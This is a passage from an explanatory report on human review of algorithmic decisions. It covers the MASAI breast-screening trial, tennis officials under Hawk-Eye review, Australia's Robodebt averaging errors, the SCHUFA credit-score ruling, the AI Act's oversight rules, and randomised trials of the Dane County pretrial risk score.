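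Appeals can expose false records, as Ruth's did. But they take up staff time and involve a long wait for the claimant, and many wrong decisions are never appealed. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists obstacles that earlier researchers had found, including decisions that nobody announced or properly explained, missing instructions on how to appeal, and the cost of going to court. A successful appeal also corrects only one case, unless someone checks how many others have the same fault.

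### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Swedish screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could decide which scans needed both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

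In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. If the software failed to analyse a scan, two radiologists read it, as usual. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to display the marks only after finishing their own reading. They were also supposed to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, they could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

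| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which concern interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

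The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The trial met that standard, since the upper end of the confidence interval is 18% higher. But the confidence interval also includes a ratio of 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The article is right about the count but leaves out this uncertainty.

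The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the calculation counts only known cancers. For the AI group, it is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), where 338 is the number of cancers found at screening and 82 is the number of interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was 420 against 355, although random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest probably consists of cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, which could be a benefit, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, where needless treatment is the greatest concern.

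In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's score before they read the scan, so the two checks were not independent. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it was not, which might counter the tendency to miss rare things. The radiologists did not simply follow the score, and recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top-risk group despite the instruction.

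The trial tested the scores, the marks and the software's allocation of readers together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from each. The radiologists also knew which group each scan belonged to. All 16 worked in one Swedish region with one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and most were very experienced. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, results depend on the tool and on how a clinic uses it. The paper cites another Swedish study, in which one radiologist plus AI found only 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The published MASAI results do not cover deaths from breast cancer. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless started to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

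### Tennis officials after electronic review

People may decide differently once they know that someone can check and reverse their decisions. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) examines this in men's professional tennis. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an official's call on whether a ball was in or out. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, then shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed, and a wrong call is publicly reversed. Because Hawk-Eye had recorded some tournaments before players could challenge calls, the researchers could count officials' errors both without review (109 matches) and with it (589 matches).

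Officials called more close balls in when their calls could be reviewed. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it.

The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to reverse than a wrong "in" call. When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" during a rally was out, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too. Within a match, officials also tended to avoid repeating the type of error that Hawk-Eye had just exposed, especially if it was a wrong "out" call.

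Almog and colleagues found no sign overall that people get careless, as is often feared, when they expect a machine to catch their mistakes. For balls that landed within 100 mm of the line, the error rate before correction was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. But for serves that landed within 20 mm, the error rate was 7.3 points higher.

The unadjusted figures show how the officials' response affected the final calls:

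| Errors per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review, before correction | With review, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" calls | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Wrong "out" calls | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
| Total | 13.89 | 12.46 | 9.02 |

Players challenged too few calls for review to fix most errors. Review corrected about a third of the wrong "in" calls and a fifth of the wrong "out" calls. If officials had called balls as before, the same correction rates would have left 10.20 errors per 100 calls, so the change in how they called balls reduced the number of errors left after review. But that change would have made review less valuable if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call.

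Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and something else may have changed at the same time. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They cite two 2026 studies of baseball umpires with similar findings.

Benefit offices have a similar imbalance, since claimants appeal against refusals but not against payments they should not have received. A reviewer who dislikes being reversed could avoid it by approving doubtful claims. The tennis results don't show that reviewers do this, but they are a good reason for an agency to measure first decisions again after introducing a new check.

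### How Robodebt turned correct records into false debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015, expanded in September 2016 and relied on averaged income until November 2019. The main account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview.

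A hypothetical example shows how the averaging error arose. Kerry Doyle packs fruit for 13 fortnights and earns A$1,600 in each, or $20,800 in total. For the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, she has no work, claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $150 that a person earns in a fortnight.

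| Per fortnight | While she works | While she claims |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $1,600 | $0 |
| Averaged pay | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | No claim | $225 |

The tax office has only Kerry's annual total. Spread over 26 fortnights, it comes to $800 a fortnight, which is $650 above the limit and would reduce her benefit by $325. Over 13 fortnights of claims, that creates a debt of $4,225, although she owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $4,647.50.

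Checking the incoming data would not have caught this error, because the employer reported her annual pay correctly and so did she. The error came from using an annual total to estimate her earnings in individual fortnights. The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with it. Peter Whiteford, an expert who analysed data for the commission, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had pointed out the flaw in 2017.

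Earlier checks also compared tax records with benefit records, but a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files that looked most likely to contain large overpayments. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for details. A phone call to Kerry's employer would have established when she had worked.

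Robodebt removed most of this work, because the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. By late 2016 the scheme was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the officers had reviewed in a year. Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months and some employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

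If someone didn't respond, the system averaged their income. Many people never received the letter because the department had an old address, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% got in touch. If a person responded and confirmed that the annual figure was right, as Kerry truthfully could, the system also averaged it, without warning them first. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

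### Why appeals did not stop it

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting on many people with demonstrably false debts. Some of them appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Several tribunal members cancelled debts because averaged income alone could not prove that a person owed anything. This reasoning applied to every debt based only on averaging.

According to the Royal Commission, the department followed these rulings for each person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at its first level, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily learn of them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second level would have made the cases public, but the department did not appeal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)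 reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a major 2017 ruling against the scheme.

Few people were in a position to appeal, because the debt notices didn't explain the calculation and recipients had to work it out before they could challenge it. Some people paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't prove the debt was wrong.

An outside check failed because it relied on the organisation it was checking. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined Robodebt in early 2017. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and at first withheld the 2014 advice against it. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials wrongly told him that the scheme had since changed to address the problem. Staff of the department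 that ran the scheme also contributed heavily to his report, which concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate based on the information available. Ministers then cited the report as independent proof that the scheme was lawful.

The averaging ended only after court cases. When one recipient challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. That September, the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government settled a second case in November and stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, almost three years after the errors became public. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

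The commission recommended that agencies give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions and let independent experts examine the rules behind them. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level rulings, and officials to tell senior staff about them. The Australian Government has accepted all 56 recommendations, in full or in principle.

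## What the law counts as human involvement

Several laws give people extra protection when a computer alone decides something important about them. Such a law has to specify which stage of a process is the decision and how much a person must do for it to count as human. In Ruth Adair's case, the decision could be the score of 71, the cut-off that sent her claim to a reviewer, or the reviewer's choice to suspend it. Counting only the reviewer's choice would let an agency avoid the law by employing someone to click "confirm", while counting every score would extend the law to scores that reviewers barely look at.

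### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

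The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors in the score or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The state of Hesse's data protection authority declined to intervene, so OQ went to court. The German judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

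The CJEU applied three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, so this condition was met.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" where the score is too low, so the score affected applicants significantly.

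Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. On this reasoning, having a loan officer involved doesn't make the score any less automated. The officer's behaviour matters only as evidence of how much the score affects the applicant.

The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank would have to explain its own automated decisions but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

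If a firm only supplies scores but its customers draw strongly on them, the firm cannot lawfully produce them unless one of the three exceptions applies, and it must provide the safeguards. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that these duties fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The German judges doubted that their national law provided a valid exception, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

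### How strongly is "strongly"?

The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks did with it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. Testing the scoring model alone can't show which it is, so a supplier has to know how its customers use the score.

The judgment doesn't set a percentage, and a high refusal rate can be misleading. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If loan officers judged the same files without seeing the score, they would refuse 90 at the first bank and 40 at the second. The score therefore adds 5 refusals at the first bank and 55 at the second. To tell these banks apart, a court would need evidence of algorithmic sensitivity, such as the results of having officers decide a sample of files again without the score.

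VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, raises the same difficulty. An external audit found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about whether officers exercised their own judgement.

### Definitions in Britain and California

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" for businesses that make significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs or healthcare. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

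| | When a person's role is enough | What follows if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | The decision does not rest solely on automated processing | The decision is prohibited unless a contract, a law or consent allows it |
| Britain | There is "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | The decision is generally allowed with safeguards similar to the EU's, but stricter limits apply if it uses sensitive data, such as health records |
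| California | The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision | The business must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out |

The British Act doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't qualify. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it.

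California's definition is easier to apply. A loan officer who confirms a recommendation without opening the file fails the test because she has analysed nothing. An officer who studies the file but must follow the software's recommendation also fails, because he lacks authority. A third officer studies every file, is free to disagree, and agrees 98% of the time. She passes even if she misses most of the software's errors, because the definition covers what reviewers know, do and are allowed to do, but not how often they are right.

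Ruth's reviewer would probably also meet the Californian standard for human involvement, if it applied to a benefit agency. He understood the score, read the file and could have let the payment continue, but the file was wrong. The standard can exclude rubber-stamping, but even a diligent reviewer may lack the evidence to notice such an error.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI whether or not a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring, sorting job applications and marking exams among the "high-risk" uses. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and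 proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of possible automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

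The clause on automation bias is weaker because it requires only awareness, and neither the training in Qazi's first trial nor the warning in the Commission's own hiring and lending experiment stopped people from following flawed advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a provider might satisfy its wording with clear instructions and a working override button.

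Much of what weakens a reviewer is also outside the provider's control, because the organisation that uses the system decides how many files a reviewer gets and whether to punish overrides. The Act separately requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) still find too little in the Act about how organisations should arrange oversight. Their law article, *Better Together?*, is separate from the child-protection experiment of the same title described earlier.

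None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. That timeline also lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that are already in use before the rules take effect. A benefit agency could therefore run an existing model for several more years before Article 14 covers it.

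The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Providers therefore still have no official standard for adequate human oversight. The same regulation also relaxed the duty to train staff. Organisations must still take measures to help employees learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that employees know enough about it.

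### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies of this kind. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them wrongly assume people can oversee an algorithm well enough to prevent harm.

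Green argues that people often can't oversee algorithms effectively. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge how accurate a tool is. He also argues that oversight rules therefore do harm, because they make it acceptable to use tools too faulty to be trusted alone. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the managers who bought the tool or the company that built it.

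The first claim has good experimental support but doesn't hold in every workplace. In Allegheny County, staff with access to the original records largely made up for scores that were too low. The second claim is harder to test, because it depends on whether agencies would have rejected a faulty tool if no rule had let them rely on a reviewer. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is one example that fits the second claim. The EDPS reports that it sometimes recommended unsafe treatments, and that its providers had assumed doctors would catch the errors. Many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to do so.

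Green would place the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for a given decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. An agency that promised that reviewers would catch false matches, for example, would have to show that they do. The public could then examine the agency's justification and evidence, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

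This proposal has drawbacks. While an agency gathers evidence, it keeps using the existing process, which may be worse than the algorithm. Evidence from before launch can also go out of date when the model or the workload changes, so the agency would have to seek approval again from time to time.

### What a person offers besides accuracy

Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. *Better Together?* gives two others. One is accountability, because an AI system can't be sued, compensate a victim or be deterred by the prospect of paying. The other is empathy. A teacher who speaks to a failing student may learn of an undiagnosed learning disability or of younger siblings who need care, and can then extend a deadline or change the form of an exam. A system that applies the same standard to everyone would penalise the student for circumstances it had no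 record of.

These are good reasons to let people speak to someone who can depart from the usual result, even if that person is no more accurate than the model, but weaker reasons to have an employee check outputs in an office. Ruth's reviewer never spoke to her, so he gave her no hearing and had no chance to consider her circumstances. Accountability also depends on what the reviewer could have done. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

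The reply and Green's proposal are compatible. A law could guarantee a hearing for its own sake and still require evidence from an agency that presents human review as a protection against errors.

### What the EU's data protection supervisor recommends

The EDPS's 2025 paper comes close to this position, although it says it offers no legal interpretation and doesn't represent the supervisor's policy. It recommends a "presumption of automation by default". Where employees rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and add effective safeguards. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but applies it to an organisation's own staff.

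The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair. Poland's job centres show how an organisation can fail to provide that freedom. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override its choices, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

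The EDPS says regular external audits should cover the people as well as the software. An auditor would check how often staff follow the system uncritically, whether they see its output before forming a view, whether they have enough time, and whether their managers welcome disagreement. The paper also describes a technique from airport security that keeps screeners alert and records what they miss. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them.

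The EDPS cites Green in calling for public evaluation and approval before deployment. It says systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned rather than left for reviewers to correct. It also calls for standard measures of how well human oversight detects and corrects errors.

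## How to test a whole decision process

An organisation that is considering a tool needs to know how its decisions, or their outcomes, would differ with and without the tool if everything else stayed the same. For an outcome Y, such as a new arrest or a wrongful suspension,

effect of the tool = E[Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

where Y_i(1) is the outcome for person i if the decision-maker has the tool, Y_i(0) is the outcome if they don't, and E is again the average. For each person, one of the two values is always missing.

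### What stored records leave out

Stored records can't supply the missing value, because they don't show what a reviewer would have done with a score they never saw. They also leave out many outcomes, because past decisions determine which outcomes become known. A court mainly learns whether someone would commit a crime while awaiting trial by releasing them, and a benefits agency mainly learns whether a claim is incorrect by investigating it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

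Suppose 200 arrested people have the same high risk score. A judge releases the 100 who have jobs and families nearby, and 20 of them reoffend. If the judge had released the other 100, 50 of them would have reoffended. The recorded reoffending rate for this score is 20%, but it would have been 35% if all 200 had been released. Adjusting for age and criminal history wouldn't correct the figure, because the judge relied on facts that the records don't contain.

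### A trial of a pretrial risk score

Random assignment solves part of this problem. The admissions experiment randomized which of two scores officers saw, and an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether a judge saw any score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County experiment, which tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to estimate how risky it is to release someone before trial. It scores the risks of missing a court date and of new crime from 1 to 6, and has a warning flag for violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

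A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's job or family. The interim data cover 1,891 people at their first arrest in the study.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
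|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation more often when the judge saw it (75.5%) than when the judge did not (69.9%). But the PSA made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and these changes almost cancelled out in the overall share of signature bonds. Anyone who measured only this share would have concluded that the judge ignored the PSA.

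The final results show the same pattern (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Yet the rate of new criminal activity was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The PSA also had no detectable effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

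Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have been poor at distinguishing risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail itself may have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under a more lenient bail decision but not under a stricter one. If the PSA changed the decision for 13% of those people, it would change the outcome for at most 0.65% of everyone arrested. A trial would need about 75,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

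The county decided to give all eligible defendants in custody a PSA without waiting for the results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the change would start in January 2020, when the two-year follow-up had barely begun.

Trials of this kind can separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA and related policies, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. That result covers all the reforms together, so it doesn't show what the score contributed.

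### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the interim data to test whether the PSA made the judge's decisions more accurate. They count a signature bond as wrong if the person goes on to offend, and cash bail as wrong if the person would not have offended on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but random assignment makes it possible to measure how much the PSA changed its frequency.

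| Per 100 people | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |

Random assignment should give both groups about the same share of people who would not offend on a signature bond. With the PSA, 0.7 more of these people per 100 received a signature bond, so 0.7 fewer must have received unnecessary cash bail. The judge also gave signature bonds to 1.1 fewer people per 100 who went on to offend. Together, these changes amount to just under two fewer wrong decisions per 100, with a margin of error of about seven either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

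No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, but the data still limit how well the PSA could have done. In the group where the judge did not see the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and cash bail to 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. Of all 705 people in this group with signature bonds, 36 went on to commit a violent crime. The best case for the PSA is that all 36 were among the 195, and that none of the 89 would have committed a violent crime. Even then, the PSA would have been right in 125 of the 284 disagreements and the judge in the other 159, so the PSA alone would have made 34 more errors than the judge.

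The 2024 version of the paper reports that the PSA's higher error rate for violent crime was statistically significant. The PSA would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail on all three outcomes. Llama 3, a language model, was harsher than the judge too when it made the decisions from the PSA's inputs. But Llama 3 is an old model and didn't have the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so its results are a poor guide to how a current model would do with the full file.

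These comparisons assume that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That could be wrong, because the judge could also order monitoring or other conditions, which the analysis leaves out. They also assume that using the PSA in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Imai and colleagues also estimated effects separately for people who would offend only if released. This required them to assume that release never makes someone less likely to offend, and that their data included everything relevant that the judge knew. The second assumption is doubtful because the judge also heard from lawyers, so they tested how much the results depended on it. Ben-Michael and colleagues need neither assumption, but they count cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would offend without it, even if bail would not have prevented the crime.

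### When one case affects another

A judge who sees scores in half of all cases may treat the scores differently from one who sees them every day. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show mathematically that this would break the assumption that cases don't affect each other, which statisticians call no interference. They describe three ways this could happen: people may follow a tool more readily if they see it often, and less readily if it flags more cases than they can handle or after they have seen it make mistakes.

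Suppose a reviewer who disagrees with a recommendation follows it with probability

J = b + a × share of earlier cases with a score

where b is 0.2 and a is 0.4. Suppose also that always following the tool would raise the share of claims suspended by 10 percentage points. In a trial that shows scores in a random half of cases, J settles at 0.4, so the tool appears to raise suspensions by 4 points. After a full launch, J is 0.6 and the true increase is 6 points. If frequent flags instead made reviewers less responsive, the trial would overestimate the effect.

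One remedy is to randomise reviewers as well as cases. If half the reviewers see scores for all their cases and the other half see none, the trial measures the 6-point effect directly. Giving some reviewers scores for half their cases would also show how much their response depends on exposure. The trial needs many reviewers, because with only two, an agency couldn't tell the effect of the tool from the difference between the two people.

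Imai and colleagues tested for interference and found no evidence of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test compared different orderings of the cases, each with scores shown in half the cases. A judge's average exposure to scores is the same in every ordering, so the test could miss this kind of effect. Raji and Liu also ran simulations using the Dane County data and invented judges. Changing who saw the scores altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women but made little difference for white men. These simulations show how misleading a trial could be if judges behaved as the model assumes, but they don't show whether the real judge behaved that way.

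### Effects that change with practice

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with the way people change as they use a tool. They propose measuring four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that in the sixth month of a trial, reviewers make the following shares of right decisions:

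| Reviewer's experience | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 80% |
| Has the tool for the first time | 86% |
| Has had the tool throughout | 82% |
| Had the tool for five months and has just lost it | 77% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 6 points. The habituation effect is the change from repeated use, here a loss of 4 points. Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 2 points, which the agency can expect at that stage if everyone uses the tool. The skilling effect is the difference in performance between reviewers who have just lost the tool and those who never had it. Here it is −3 points, which suggests that reviewers have become worse at working alone.

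A short trial would find the 6-point gain but miss the later decline. If a tool instead did harm at first but became useful with practice, the agency could train reviewers on closed cases before launch. When a benefit fades, the agency can't tell from the numbers alone whether reviewers now trust the tool too much or have started to ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, some gain it at different times during the trial, and the rest lose it at different times. When a reviewer doesn't have the tool, it still runs silently and records what it would have recommended. The design avoids the bias that comes from randomising individual cases, but its estimates are less precise because each comparison uses fewer reviewers. It also assumes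 that the tool doesn't change during the trial and that reviewers don't influence one another, though they may in a shared office.

A trial should also give reviewers the same feedback they would get at work. Given the pattern Berger and colleagues found, a trial with unusually good feedback may overestimate a tool's benefit.

### Sound studies that do not join up

Organisations often have no trial of the whole process and try to combine separate studies instead. A developer might show that a model is accurate, and a university might show that reviewers catch most errors. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two such studies can both be sound and still not support a conclusion about the final decisions. The first study has to end where the second begins, which means that five things must match:

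| | Developer's test | Law firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object: what is under test | A language model | The model, a legal database, a drafting template and a lawyer's review |
| Population: which cases | Questions written to the test's rules | Research requests on two issues in Ontario employment law |
| Conditions: how it is used | The test provides all the materials | The software searches for current law |
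| Outcome: what counts as success | The answer matches a reference answer | The final memo has no serious defect |
| Period: when the result applies | The date of the test | The next six months |

Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant materials. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a research tool. These figures don't show how often the reviewed memos are right, because neither study measured omissions. If the tool leaves out a decisive case in 20% of memos, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are defective.

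Similarly, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of "hallucinations" (false or invented statements) because the tools searched reliable databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found that two of these tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Combining two studies can also give a wrong prediction even when they match in all five respects. Suppose a strong model makes 10 defective drafts per 100 and a weak one makes 40, and lawyers catch 90% of the defects overall. If we applied that rate to each model, we would predict that lawyers miss one defect per 100 memos with the strong model and four with the weak one. But the weak model may mostly invent citations, which are easy to spot, while the strong one mostly leaves out cases. If lawyers catch 39 of the weak model's 40 defects and 6 of the strong model's 10, they actually miss four with the strong model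 and one with the weak one.

The firm can avoid both problems by testing its own process and scoring the same drafts before and after review. Reynolds works through such a test with invented results. The firm wants to be confident that fewer than 3% of final memos are defective, and that none cites a source that can't be found.

| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | Conclusion |
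|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Acceptable |
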